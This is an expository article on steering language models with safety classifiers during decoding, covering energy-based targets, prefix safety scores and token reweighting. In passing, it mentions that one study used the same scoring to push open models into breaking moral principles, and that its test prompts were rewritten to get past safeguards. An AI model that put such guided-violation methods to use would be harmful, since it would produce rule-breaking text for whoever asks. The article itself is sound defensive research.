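# Steering language models with a safety classifier during decoding: energy-based methods

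## What it means to steer a model with a safety classifier

A language model is a neural network that computes probabilities for text and produces text by drawing from them. Developers train these models to avoid insults, dangerous instructions and other unwanted output, but the models still produce some of it. One remedy is classifier-guided decoding. Decoding is the step-by-step production of a response from the model's probabilities, and a safety classifier is a second model that estimates how likely a text is to break a stated rule. During decoding, the classifier's score makes rule-breaking text less probable without changing the language model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). In energy-based methods, the designer first specifies exactly which probabilities the steered model should have, then looks for a way to draw text from them.

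### How a language model writes

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x and the text produced so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that sum to one. The decoder picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes this loop for transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. The decoder can either draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities or take the most likely one (*Looking beyond the next token*, 2025). When it draws at random, the same prompt can produce different responses.

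The part of a response that exists at a given moment is the prefix. The response is complete when the decoder picks a special end token or reaches a length limit, and one complete run of random draws gives a sampled response, y. Its probability under the unsteered model, the base model π, is the product of the probabilities at each step:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

If the model gives the first token a probability of 0.5 and the second token, given the first, a probability of 0.2, the two-token opening has a probability of 0.1. Because the probabilities at every step sum to one, the probabilities of all possible complete responses also sum to one, so there is no need to compute their total. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues, 2020) calls such a model "locally normalized". Steering with a classifier removes the guarantee that the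 total is one.

The base distribution π also depends on the decoder's settings. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the distribution of outputs the model produces with a given temperature (a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities), stopping rule and length limit. Changing the temperature therefore changes the distribution being steered.

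### Blocking, training and steering

An operator can use a safety classifier to block text, to train the language model, or to guide the choice of text during generation. Here, "steering" means only guidance during generation.

The most familiar use is blocking, in which a guard model withholds a response if the predicted risk is too high. Most open guard models classify only complete responses, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which is a problem when a chat service displays text as it is generated. Qwen3Guard therefore comes in two versions, one that classifies whole responses and one with an extra output layer that checks each token during generation, with a modest loss of accuracy. The evaluation in *PGuard* (2026) scores responses every 10 tokens. It compares "external" guards, which run a separate safety model over the prompt and response, with "native" guards,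 which use safety signals from inside the protected model.

A guard can act in the middle of a response and still only block it. Blocking and steering differ in what happens after a bad score. A blocking guard leaves the user with a refusal or a broken-off answer. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, point out that such a guard does not settle what the model should produce instead. A steering method must supply a replacement, which it takes from the language model's own distribution. Discarding an unacceptable response and drawing another from the same model therefore counts as steering, although it uses the same yes-or-no verdict as a blocking guard. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give this procedure as the simplest example of a decoding-time method.

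In training, the developer uses the classifier's score as a reward or penalty while adjusting the language model's weights. The developer can then discard the classifier, because its influence is in the weights. Training requires extra computation once, before deployment, whereas steering requires it for every prompt. But as Einbinder and colleagues note, the developer must repeat the training whenever the rule or the base model changes. Fine-tuning with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model has the same target distribution as the steering methods described here.

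Any change that steering makes to the model's choices may damage something the classifier does not measure, such as helpfulness, coherence or style. A sensible method should therefore lower the risk of a violation and otherwise leave the base model alone. The mathematics below is a way to state this goal precisely.

### Energy and the target distribution

Energy is a number assigned to a text, with higher values for less wanted text. The term comes from physics, where a system spends most of its time in low-energy states. Dai and Du (2026) explain in their tutorial, *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, that any energy function defines a probability distribution in which probability is proportional to exp(−energy). When a good distribution already exists, it is more convenient to start from that distribution and use the energy to correct it. Statisticians call the result a residual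 energy-based model.

For safety steering, the existing distribution is the base model, and the energy E(y) is usually the violation score v, the classifier's probability (from 0 to 1) that the finished response breaks the rule, or some function of v. The energy depends on the prompt as well, but the shorter notation will do. The target distribution is

p(y|x) = π(y|x) · exp(−λE(y)) / Z(x)

Here λ is the steering strength. At λ = 0 the exponential equals one for every response, so the steered model is the same as the base model. As λ grows, each unit of energy reduces a response's relative probability by a larger factor. If two responses differ in energy by 1/λ, steering divides the odds of the higher-energy one against the lower-energy one by about 2.7. The normalising constant Z(x) is the sum of π(y|x)·exp(−λE(y)) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities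 sum to one. Adding the same constant to every energy has no effect, because it multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor.

Why this formula, when many others would also push bad responses down? It is the unique solution to a reasonable problem. Let q be any distribution over responses that a steering method might produce, and suppose the designer wants the q that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

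F(q) = (expected energy under q) + (1/λ) · KL(q‖π)

Expected energy is the average energy of the responses that q produces, which is the average violation score when E = v. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖π), measures how far q has moved from the base model π. It is the average of log(q(y|x)/π(y|x)) over responses drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if q ever produces a response to which the base model gives zero probability. The factor 1/λ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, so the smaller λ is, the closer q stays to π.

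The solution takes three lines. Multiply F by λ and write both terms as one average over q:

λF(q) = average of log[ q(y|x) / (π(y|x)·exp(−λE(y))) ]

The denominator is p(y|x) multiplied by Z(x), from the definition of the target. Taking Z(x) out of the logarithm leaves

λF(q) = KL(q‖p) − log Z(x)

The term log Z(x) does not depend on q, and KL(q‖p) is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the minimum is at the target distribution p. Korbak and colleagues use this identity to derive the result, and Einbinder and colleagues prove the single-token version with Lagrange multipliers.

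Without the KL term, the best q puts all its probability on the response with the lowest energy, so the model always gives the same answer to a given prompt. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that a better classifier would not fix it, because even if the score captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a model that could produce only the top-scoring text. With an imperfect classifier the outcome is worse, because the lowest-energy text may be an oddity that the classifier misjudges. The KL term guards against this at least partly, since the base model gives gibberish a tiny probability.

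The same balance appears in the logarithm of the target. Wang and colleagues combine both terms into one total energy, −log π(y|x) + λE(y) in the symbols used here, which increases as a response becomes less plausible or more unwanted. Notation varies widely between papers. The β of Korbak and colleagues is 1/λ, while the β of Wang and colleagues is λ. Both papers also reward good text, whereas the formula above penalises bad text, so the sign differs but the target is the same.

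If E(y) = −log(1 − v(y)) and λ = 1, the exponential equals 1 − v(y), the probability that the response is safe. By Bayes' rule, the target is then the base model's distribution *given that the response is safe*, and Z(x) is the probability that an unsteered response to the prompt is safe. In Bayesian terms, π is the prior, the response being safe is the evidence, and p is the posterior.

A designer can also enforce two rules at once by adding their energies, so that only responses that do well on both keep most of their probability. Dai and Du caution that this works in practice only if each energy is accurate and their scales match. A rule whose scores run from 0 to 10 will outweigh one whose scores run from 0 to 1.

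### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses and the rule forbids insults. The base model gives an insulting reply a probability of 0.6, a curt one 0.3 and a courteous one 0.1. The classifier gives them violation scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.05, respectively. With E = v and λ = 3, the calculation is as follows.

| Response | Base probability | Violation score | exp(−3v) | Product | New probability |
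|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.067 | 0.040 | 0.14 |
| Curt | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.549 | 0.165 | 0.57 |
| Courteous | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.861 | 0.086 | 0.30 |

The products sum to Z = 0.291. Dividing each product by Z gives the last column, whose entries do not quite sum to one because of rounding. The expected violation score falls from 0.61 to 0.25, and the KL divergence from the base model is about 0.48 nats.

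The curt reply is the most likely, although the courteous one has a better violation score. The base model gives the curt reply three times the probability of the courteous one, and a score gap of 0.15 is too small to reverse that at λ = 3. The insulting reply still has a probability of 0.14, so about one user in seven receives it. The formula lowers the probability of bad text but sets it to zero only if the energy is infinite.

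The target distribution has an F of 0.41, where F is the expected violation plus a third of the KL divergence from the original model, and lower is better. Three other ways of handling the same responses do worse. Leaving the model alone gives an F of 0.61, all of it from violation. Always giving the courteous reply cuts the expected violation to 0.05 but raises the KL divergence to 2.30, so F is 0.82, worse than leaving the model alone. Forbidding the insult and redrawing until another reply comes up gives the other two replies probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, with an F of 0.47.

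These results depend on λ, which controls how far steering moves the model from its original distribution. At λ = 10, the insult's probability falls below 0.001, the courteous reply becomes the most likely at 0.60, and the KL divergence reaches 1.18. A setting of λ = 3 is too low for anyone who considers even one insult intolerable.

### Why the target needs a sampling procedure

Z is quick to compute for three responses but infeasible to compute for real text. In the experiments of Bakhtin and colleagues, the vocabulary had 50,096 tokens and each continuation was 40 tokens long. Z is therefore a sum over 50,096 to the power of 40 possible texts, roughly a 1 followed by 188 zeros, and the energy of each text would have to be computed. Responses from current chat models are often far longer than 40 tokens, and Z is different for every prompt.

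An estimate of Z is possible, because it equals the average of exp(−λE) over responses drawn from the base model. That helps with measuring how well a model predicts text, which is what Bakhtin and colleagues wanted it for. It does not solve the problem of writing. To produce text from the target one token at a time, the decoder needs the target's probability for each next token, which is

(base probability of the token) × (average of exp(−λE) over completions that follow the token) / (the same average over completions from the current prefix)

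The base model gives the first factor immediately, but the averages are over every possible continuation of the response, and the classifier has not scored any of them yet. Bakhtin and colleagues derive this formula but use it only to examine their model qualitatively, because it requires too much computation for ordinary generation.

Comparing two finished responses is much easier because Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. In the example, the odds of the insulting reply against the curt one are 0.6/0.3 multiplied by exp(−3 × 0.7), or about 0.24, and the third reply does not affect them. A decoder can therefore draw several complete responses and choose among them by score without knowing Z. Another option is to train a model to predict the missing averages from the prefix and use its predictions to adjust each token's probability. Practical steering methods use one or both of these approaches,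 and most only approximate the target.

Korbak and colleagues point out that choosing the target distribution and sampling from it are separate problems, and either can fail on its own. If a steered model still insults people, the energy may be wrong, because the classifier misses some insults or λ is too low, or the energy may be right and the sampler poor. These problems need different fixes, since a better sampler applied to a bad energy will only match the wrong distribution more closely.

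### Early work

Researchers were steering language models with classifiers before safety classifiers were common. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) set out to make GPT-2 write on a chosen topic or in a chosen mood without retraining it. They started from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of a text given an attribute is proportional to the model's probability for the text multiplied by a classifier's probability that the text has the attribute. Before drawing each token, their method (PPLM) nudged GPT-2's internal activations, typically three to ten times, using the classifier's gradient, the direction in which its score rises fastest. Setting the steering strength to zero gave back the original model. They added a KL penalty because steering without it soon produced unrealistic text that still scored well with the classifier.

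They also tested the method on toxicity, using a single-layer classifier. On adversarial prompts built to provoke racist output, the share of toxic samples fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. On three ordinary prompts that named ethnic or religious groups, the share fell from 10% to 6% on the first and from 12% to 4% on the second, but rose from 8% to 10% on the third.

PPLM was also very slow. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) measured 3.1 seconds per token for it on the largest GPT-2, against 0.06 seconds for the model alone. *GeDi* replaced the gradients with a smaller language model that computes how probable each next token is in wanted text and in unwanted text. Comparing the two probabilities classifies every candidate token at once, which cut the time to about 0.1 seconds per token. In the paper's tests, the method made GPT-2 significantly less toxic with no loss of linguistic quality.

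A classifier that looks only at the text so far can miss where a sentence is heading. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a classifier on prefixes to predict whether the finished text would have the desired attribute, and multiplied the model's next-token probabilities by that prediction. They tested it on completing Shakespeare's couplets, where the second line must scan, rhyme and end a sentence. FUDGE met all three conditions in 44% of the lines, compared with 21% for a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task and 0% for plain GPT-2 and PPLM. In one successful line, the model wrote "pretty" before "clear", which put "clear" on the tenth syllable, where it rhymed with "fear".

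The energy formulation developed alongside these methods. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) showed that, among the distributions that satisfy a set of constraints, the one that diverges least from the pretrained model is an energy-based model. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) started from the same idea, lowering each text's log-probability by how much it violates the constraints, and treated sampling from the resulting distribution as the hard part.

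In 2020, Bakhtin and colleagues used a discriminator for a different purpose, to make machine-generated text more like human writing. They trained it to tell the two apart, then used its score as an energy on top of a fixed language model, so that text that looked machine-written became less likely. In most comparisons between the stronger versions of this combined model and ordinary language models, human raters preferred the combined model's text 56% to 60% of the time. The discriminator alone gave blocks of random tokens a lower energy than real writing, apparently because it had learned what its own generator's output looks like and classified anything else as human. This wasn't a problem for the combined model, because the language model already made random tokens extremely improbable.

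## Building the classifier and choosing its scores

### What counts as a violation

A safety classifier can penalise only what its developers have defined and labelled as a violation. They usually define violations with a list of harm categories, such as toxic language or social bias, and label examples of each. The classifier then gives one score per category or a single score for all of them. Adding a category later requires new labelled examples and retraining.

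A more flexible design makes the rule part of the input. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2023) built such a classifier in *DENEVIL*, while searching for prompts that lead language models to break moral principles. They selected 522 principles, each a short sentence, such as one forbidding swearing at people. They grouped these into the five categories of moral foundations theory, a framework from social psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The classifier takes a principle followed by a completion and estimates whether the completion complies, so the same text can score differently under different principles. For example, a story about an employee who lies to protect a colleague might break a rule about honesty but satisfy one about loyalty.

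The training data were stories that follow or break a principle: 5,185 from a human-written collection, 5,185 from open-source models and 4,513 from OpenAI's models. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned two classifiers on them, one from RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller model, and one from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Both were about 90% accurate on held-out stories. On 1,000 pairs of stories by GPT-4, which wrote none of the training data, accuracy fell to about 80% for both, so using the larger model did not prevent the drop. This matters for steering because the base model is often newer than the models that wrote the classifier's training data.

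A violation score also doesn't measure how severe the violation would be. When Duan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the consequences of breaking each principle, it put 487 in the "bad" class and 35 in the "extremely severe" class. A classifier might give a story about ignoring workplace rules a score of 0.95 and an ambiguous bomb threat 0.6, and a decoder that used these scores directly would penalise the story more heavily than the threat. To avoid this, the developer must give each principle its own weight in the energy. Duan and colleagues worked with one principle at a time and acknowledge that real situations often involve several, which may conflict.

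### From violation score to energy

The classifier outputs a probability v, which must be converted to an energy E for the target distribution. Four conversions are natural: v itself; −log(1 − v); the raw logit, log(v/(1 − v)), which a single-output classifier computes before converting it to a probability; and a penalty that is zero up to a cut-off and infinite above it. The table shows the factor exp(−λE) by which each conversion multiplies a response's base probability at λ = 1. Because the results are then rescaled, only the ratios within a row matter.

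| Energy | v = 0.5 | v = 0.9 | v = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| −log(1 − v) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Raw logit | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Infinite above 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With E = v, a near-certain violation is penalized only slightly more than a probable one. At λ = 1, raising v from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces a response's relative weight by 9%. The penalty is also limited to a factor of exp(−λ), reached at v = 1, so making a certain violation a thousand times less likely relative to a perfectly safe response requires λ of about 6.9. At that strength, a response with a score of 0.05 gains a factor of 2.8 over one with a score of 0.2, although both are probably fine.

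The energy −log(1 − v) has the opposite shape, nearly flat for safe text and steep for unsafe text. At λ = 1, raising v from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts a response's weight tenfold, while raising it from 0.05 to 0.2 cuts the weight by a factor of only 1.19. The Bayesian reading at λ = 1 holds only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate, and small errors in high scores change the weight a lot. If the classifier gives 0.99 when the right score is 0.97, the response gets a third of the weight it should have. The same error under E = v changes the weight by 2%. Software should compute this energy from the logit s, as log(1 + exp(s)), because a score that rounds to exactly 1 would otherwise produce an infinite penalty.

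Near v = 1, the raw logit is almost identical to −log(1 − v), but at the safe end it has no floor. A response with a score of 0.0001 gains a factor of about 100 over one with a score of 0.01, so the decoder strongly favours one harmless response over another. Reward models trained on human preferences have the same property. In the standard Bradley–Terry form, the difference between two rewards is the log-odds that a person prefers one response to the other, and rewards have no upper limit. This suits a general notion of quality, where any improvement counts, but it suits safety less well if the aim is to leave safe text alone.

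An infinite penalty on responses that score above a cut-off preserves the base model's relative probabilities among the responses it allows. But it ignores how far a score is from the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.8, for example, it allows a response scoring 0.79, and it excludes responses scoring 0.81, 0.9 and 0.99 alike. The steering strength no longer has any effect, so the cut-off determines how strict the steering is. If every available response scores above the cut-off, the target distribution does not exist, and the decoder needs a fallback.

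The four energies give noticeably different models when applied to the three replies from the earlier example. The first energy uses λ = 3, as before, and the two logarithmic energies use λ = 1.

| Response (violation score) | Base | v | −log(1 − v) | Raw logit | Infinite above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting (0.90) | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Curt (0.20) | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
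| Courteous (0.05) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The raw logit nearly eliminates the insult, but it also makes the courteous reply the most common one, which goes beyond forbidding insults. When the goal is only to forbid something, −log(1 − v) or a cut-off is the better starting point. If the classifier tends to be overconfident, E = v reduces the effect of its errors.

### Free energy as a sign of unfamiliar text

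All four conversions assume that v means something for the text at hand. A classifier will produce a confident score for almost any input, including text unlike anything in its training data. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a warning signal that needs no retraining. For a classifier with one logit fᵢ per class, it is

free energy = −T · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ/T)

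where T is a temperature, usually 1. Despite the name, this is separate from the energy E in the target distribution. High free energy suggests that the input is unlike the training data.

Suppose a classifier's safe and unsafe logits are 2 and 6 for one response and −3 and 1 for another. The unsafe logit is four higher in both cases, so the softmax gives v = 0.98 for each, but the free energies at T = 1 are −6.02 and −1.02. The softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, whereas free energy also depends on their overall level, which is higher for the first response. Liu and colleagues give a real example from an image classifier trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. Its confidence was 1.0 for a familiar image and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, but the free energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

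*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) explains why the level of the logits might indicate how familiar an input is. It treats each logit as the negative energy of an input paired with a label, so the probability of the pair is proportional to exp(fᵢ/T). Summing over the labels gives the probability of the input alone, and its negative logarithm is −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ/T) plus a constant that is the same for every input. If the logits do describe such a distribution, inputs with lower free energy are more probable. Ordinary classifier training does not ensure this, because adding the same number to both logits leaves the training loss unchanged, so the loss never directly fixes their level. The link between free energy and familiarity is therefore only a tendency, which a developer has to check.

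In Liu and colleagues' image tests, the tendency was useful but far from reliable. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, free energy also accepted 33% of unfamiliar ones on average, compared with 51% for softmax confidence. The 33% fell to about 3% when the training loss included a term that lowered free energy for familiar images and raised it for a separate collection of unrelated ones. A text classifier could be trained the same way if its developer can collect suitably unfamiliar text.

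A classifier with a single logit s cannot benefit from a free-energy score. It is equivalent to a classifier with the logits 0 and s, so its free energy at T = 1 is −log(1 + exp(s)), which equals log(1 − v) and so adds no information beyond v. Small safety probes often have a single output, and a developer who wants a free-energy score must give them at least two and train them accordingly.

Free energy also has nothing to do with harm. A common insult in plain English is familiar and harmful, and a recipe in a rare dialect may be unfamiliar and harmless. Using free energy alone as the penalty would steer the model towards conventional text and do little about conventional insults. It makes more sense as a check on v, and there are two simple ways to build that in. One is to add a penalty only for unusually high values:

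E = −log(1 − v) + w · max(0, u − 2)

Here u is the free energy measured in standard deviations from its average on ordinary responses, and w is a weight. Responses within two standard deviations of the average keep their usual energy. The other method does not change the energy, but sends responses with a high u to a slower, stronger judge. This avoids penalizing text merely for being unusual, but requires more computation.

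*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) offers a template for the first approach. It subtracts each class's average logit before computing free energy, because some classes have high logits whatever the input. It then standardises the result on familiar data and combines it with two other signals: how close the classifier is to changing its decision, and how much its output changes when the image is flipped or cropped. A signal gets more weight when it goes beyond its normal range. On images altered to fool the classifier, TriScore separated altered from ordinary inputs better on average than 15 other methods, across four networks. However, the attacks did not target TriScore itself, and a steered decoder is a harder test because it will push down any term in the energy. This evidence and that of Liu and colleagues come from images, so they do not directly support combining free energy with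 v for text decoding, which is a design option to test.

### Why finished-text classifiers fail on prefixes

A decoder that intervenes during generation has to score unfinished text. A classifier trained on finished responses detects no insult in the prefix "You are an absolute", though the next word may be "idiot" or "star". It can also wrongly flag the prefix "He called her an idiot, and", which contains an insult, though the response may go on to explain why the remark was wrong.

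*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained only on complete responses can assign any value to a prefix, because the training loss never includes one. The problem is therefore more than a shortage of examples. In the paper's extreme case, the model gives every prefix a reward of zero and the complete response its correct reward. Its training loss is perfect, yet a decoder that uses it to choose tokens behaves exactly like the base model until the last token. Real networks usually generalise better than this, although the training doesn't require them to.

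Their main target was ARGS, a decoding method that scores each candidate token by adding the base model's score to that of a reward model trained on finished text. Their version, PARGS, trains the reward model on prefixes. If people preferred response A to response B, the first ten tokens of A count as preferred to the first ten of B, and likewise at other lengths. On summaries of Reddit posts by GPT-2 Large, average reward, measured by a separate reward model trained on full responses, rose from 1.57 with ARGS to 2.36 with PARGS, with standard errors of about 0.2. GPT-4 preferred the PARGS summary 73% of the time. On a dialogue task with Llama 2, PARGS scored −0.88 and the best earlier token-level method scored −0.97, a difference smaller than the standard error.

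Scoring less often reduces the difficulty. CARDS, for example, scores whole segments of text, but a segment can still end before the insult appears.

### The prefix safety score

What a decoder needs at a prefix is a forecast. The prefix safety score V is the probability that the response will turn out safe if the base model finishes it from that point:

V(x, y₁…yₜ) = probability under π that the finished response is safe, given the prompt x and the tokens y₁ to yₜ

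Most papers call V the value function. Before the first token, V is the base model's safety rate for the prompt. After the last token, V is 1 or 0 if every finished response is labeled either safe or unsafe. In between, V at any prefix is the average of its values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Suppose that after "You are an absolute" the base model continues with "star" with probability 0.7 and "idiot" with probability 0.3, and that V is 0.99 after "star" and 0.02 after "idiot". Then V before that token is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.70.

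This score supplies the averages that the previous section found too expensive to compute. If the target is the base distribution conditional on safety, the exact probability of the next token is

π(token) × V(prefix with the token) / V(prefix)

In the example, "star" rises from 0.7 to 0.99 and "idiot" falls from 0.3 to 0.01. Duan and colleagues used the same ratio to make open models break a principle. They divided the *violation* probability after each token by the violation probability before it, raised the result to an adjustable power, and multiplied the token's probability by it.

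### Training the score

V depends on the base model as well as the rule, so its training data normally comes from the base model. In the basic procedure, the developer samples one or more complete responses to each prompt in a set. A finished-text classifier, a human or a large language model then labels each response safe or unsafe, and every prefix gets the label of its full response. The developer then trains a network to predict that label from the prefix.

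Labelling a harmless opening "unsafe" because of what came 50 tokens later still produces the right answer on average. If the base model finishes a certain prefix safely 90 times in 100, that prefix appears in the data with 90 safe labels and 10 unsafe ones. Predicting 0.9, which is V for that prefix, then minimises both squared error and the usual classification loss. Exact prefixes rarely repeat in real data, so the network's estimate depends on labels from similar prefixes and is noisy when the dataset is small.

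Temporal-difference learning reduces the noise by training the prediction at one prefix towards the prediction at a slightly longer prefix, without waiting for the final label. However, errors in later predictions can spread to earlier ones. Value Augmented Sampling (VAS), one of the methods compared below, uses this approach.

The predictor can be very small. A language model computes a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, at every token, and a probe is a small network that takes this list as input. Einbinder and colleagues use a three-layer probe trained on labels from a language-model judge. A probe adds little computation because the base model already produces the hidden state, but it requires access to the model's internals and works only with that model. A separate language model with one extra output takes more compute but is easier to use with other base models. Both kinds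 of predictor are limited by their labels, so even one that fit them perfectly would reproduce the judge's mistakes.

The number of calls also matters, because an ordinary scorer runs once for every candidate token. Rashid and colleagues estimate that scoring ten candidates per step with a small reward model adds 47% to the computation of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. It adds 430% for GPT-2 Large, which is much closer in size to the reward model. A later paper, *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025), gives the reward model one output for every token in the vocabulary, so one call scores all possible next tokens. This reduced average generation time on the Reddit summaries from 19.4 seconds to 2.99 seconds.

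### Should a prefix get its average or its best outcome?

The 2025 paper also objects to scoring a prefix by the average reward of its continuations. Suppose one prefix leads, with equal probability, to a response with a reward of 6 or one with a reward of −6, while another always leads to a reward of 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so a decoder that follows them picks the second prefix and misses the best response. Controlled decoding, which trains on samples from the base model much as described above, has this problem. PARGS can make a similar mistake for a different reason. If a prefix begins one winning response and two losing ones in the preference data, PARGS learns a low score for it, even if the winning response is the best of all. Rashid and colleagues propose scoring each prefix by its best continuation instead, and they train the reward model to make each prefix's score match the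 highest score one token later.

Scoring a prefix by its best possible continuation would work poorly for safety. Almost any prefix has a safe continuation, even if only an apology and a refusal, so nearly every prefix would score close to 1 and the score wouldn't distinguish risky prefixes from safe ones. The average score over continuations reflects how likely the base model is to continue unsafely.

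The target distribution weights a prefix by the average of exp(−λE) over its continuations. If E is the negative of the reward and λ = 1, the risky prefix in the example has a weight of about 202 and the steady one about 55, so the risky one ranks higher. At λ = 0.1 the weights are 1.19 and 1.49, and the steady one ranks higher. A plain average of graded rewards can therefore rank prefixes wrongly when steering is strong. This problem doesn't arise with yes-or-no labels. If every finished response is either safe, with E = 0, or unsafe, with E = 1, the weight is V + (1 − V)·exp(−λ), which increases with V at every positive λ.

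### Retraining on steered text

A prefix scorer trained on the base model's own text has another weakness that appears only during steering. Steering makes some prefixes common that the base model rarely produced, and the scorer's training data contained the fewest examples of these. Strong steering also favours prefixes that the scorer overrates, so its errors on them do more harm than its average accuracy suggests.

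Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) address this in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* with Iterative Value Refinement. They sample four responses per prompt from the base model, score them with a reward model, and train a value function, which is like V but predicts average reward instead of a safety probability. They then steer the base model with it at a strength of 2 (β in their notation), sample four new responses per prompt, and train again on the results. In their dialogue tests, a third round of training added little, as did a fifth sample per prompt.

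To measure the effect, they had the decoder sample several continuations at each block and keep those with the highest predicted value. The table gives approximate average rewards.

| Value function | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 3.2 | not stated |
| Prefix scorer in the style of FUDGE | 4.05 | 2.7 |
| VAS | 4.15 | 2.7 |
| Four samples per prompt, one round | 4.25 | 2.8 |
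| Four samples per prompt, two rounds | 4.3 | 3.1 |

Retraining on steered text accounts for 0.05 of the gain on summaries and 0.3 on dialogue. The reward model that produced these scores also supplied the training labels, so some of the gain could come from fitting its quirks. GPT-4, used as a second judge, preferred the fully trained version's dialogue responses to the base model's 77.5% of the time, and VAS's responses 68.5% of the time. The paper estimates that the two-round version used eight times as much training computation as VAS, so the comparison is not quite even.

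A separate experiment on safety used 4,800 harmful questions for training and 200 for testing, all rewritten to get past a model's safeguards. LlamaGuard-2, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the responses. Liu and colleagues trained one value function on text from the standard Llama 3 chat model and another on text from an "uncensored" version, then used each to steer both models.

| Model being steered | Unsteered safety rate | Value function from standard model | Value function from uncensored model |
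|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Llama 3 | 92.9% | 96.1% | 97.5% |
| Uncensored Llama 3 | 65.3% | 81.0% | 86.2% |

The value function trained on the uncensored model's text worked better on both models. Liu and colleagues suggest that this text was more varied. A simpler possibility is that it contained more violations, because a model that responds safely 93% of the time gives a classifier few unsafe responses to learn from. With 200 test questions, the advantage on the standard model is fewer than three questions, so only the result on the uncensored model provides much evidence. That result suggests that a developer whose base model usually responds safely should get some of the unsafe examples from another source.

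A value function can be trained on another model's text because value functions transfer to some extent. Liu and colleagues trained one on responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama, and it raised the average reward of a 1-billion-parameter model from −7.7 to 3.8 and that of an 8-billion-parameter model from 7.7 to 20.4. These gains were in general instruction-following, where a scorer can help even if its probabilities are inaccurate. A threshold on V needs accurate probabilities, which depend on the model that finishes the text.

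Retraining on steered text has the same side effect. After the second round, the labels describe how responses end when the *steered* model finishes them, so the score is no longer V as defined above. A prefix that the base model would finish safely half the time may now score 0.9, because the steered model usually finishes it safely. The new score better predicts what users will receive, but it no longer fits the formula for the next token's exact probability, which requires the base model's own safety rate. A developer who wants to keep that formula can take prefixes from the steered model and let the base model finish them. This covers the unfamiliar prefixes without changing the meaning of V, but it takes more compute than reusing the steered model's complete responses, because each prefix needs fresh continuations.

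## Reweighting the next token

Once a decoder can compute the prefix safety score V, it can use the score at every token. Each step has four parts:

1. Run the base model on the prompt and prefix, and keep the k most likely next tokens as candidates.
2. Append each candidate to the prefix and compute V for each of the k extended prefixes.
3. Multiply each candidate's base probability by a factor that increases with its V.
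4. Rescale the products so that they sum to one, draw a token and append it to the prefix.

The decoder repeats these steps until it draws the end token. Yang and Klein illustrate the procedure with a model that should write formal English. "Want" and "prefer" are both candidates for the third word, and after the adjustment the decoder draws "prefer".

Because of the rescaling in step 4, only the differences between candidates matter, so reweighting can help only while the list still contains a safer option. If every candidate has a V of 0.02, for example, they all get the same factor and the base probabilities don't change, even though the response will almost certainly end up unsafe.

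### The main rules

FUDGE (2021) uses V itself as the factor. If V is accurate for every token and the list omits none, the decoder samples exactly from the base model's distribution given that the response is safe. The rule has no parameter for steering strength. Yang and Klein mention that multiplying the predictor's logits by a constant would provide one, but they leave it out because the result would no longer follow from Bayes' rule.

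Later methods use an exponential factor, which does have a strength setting. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) adds λR to each candidate's logit, where R is a small model's score between 0 and 1 and λ sets the strength. This is the same as multiplying the candidate's probability by exp(λR). Deng and Raffel trained their toxicity scorer on two million human-rated comments, so R predicts how people would rate the text. It differs slightly from V, which depends on how this particular base model will finish the text.

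*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee et al., 2023) and *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (VAS; Han, Shenfeld et al., 2024) multiply each token's probability by exp(λV), where V is the base model's own value function. Controlled decoding applies this factor to the whole vocabulary. VAS scores only the top k tokens and gives every other token the average V of those k, so it can still sample tokens outside the top k, unlike FUDGE and reward-augmented decoding.

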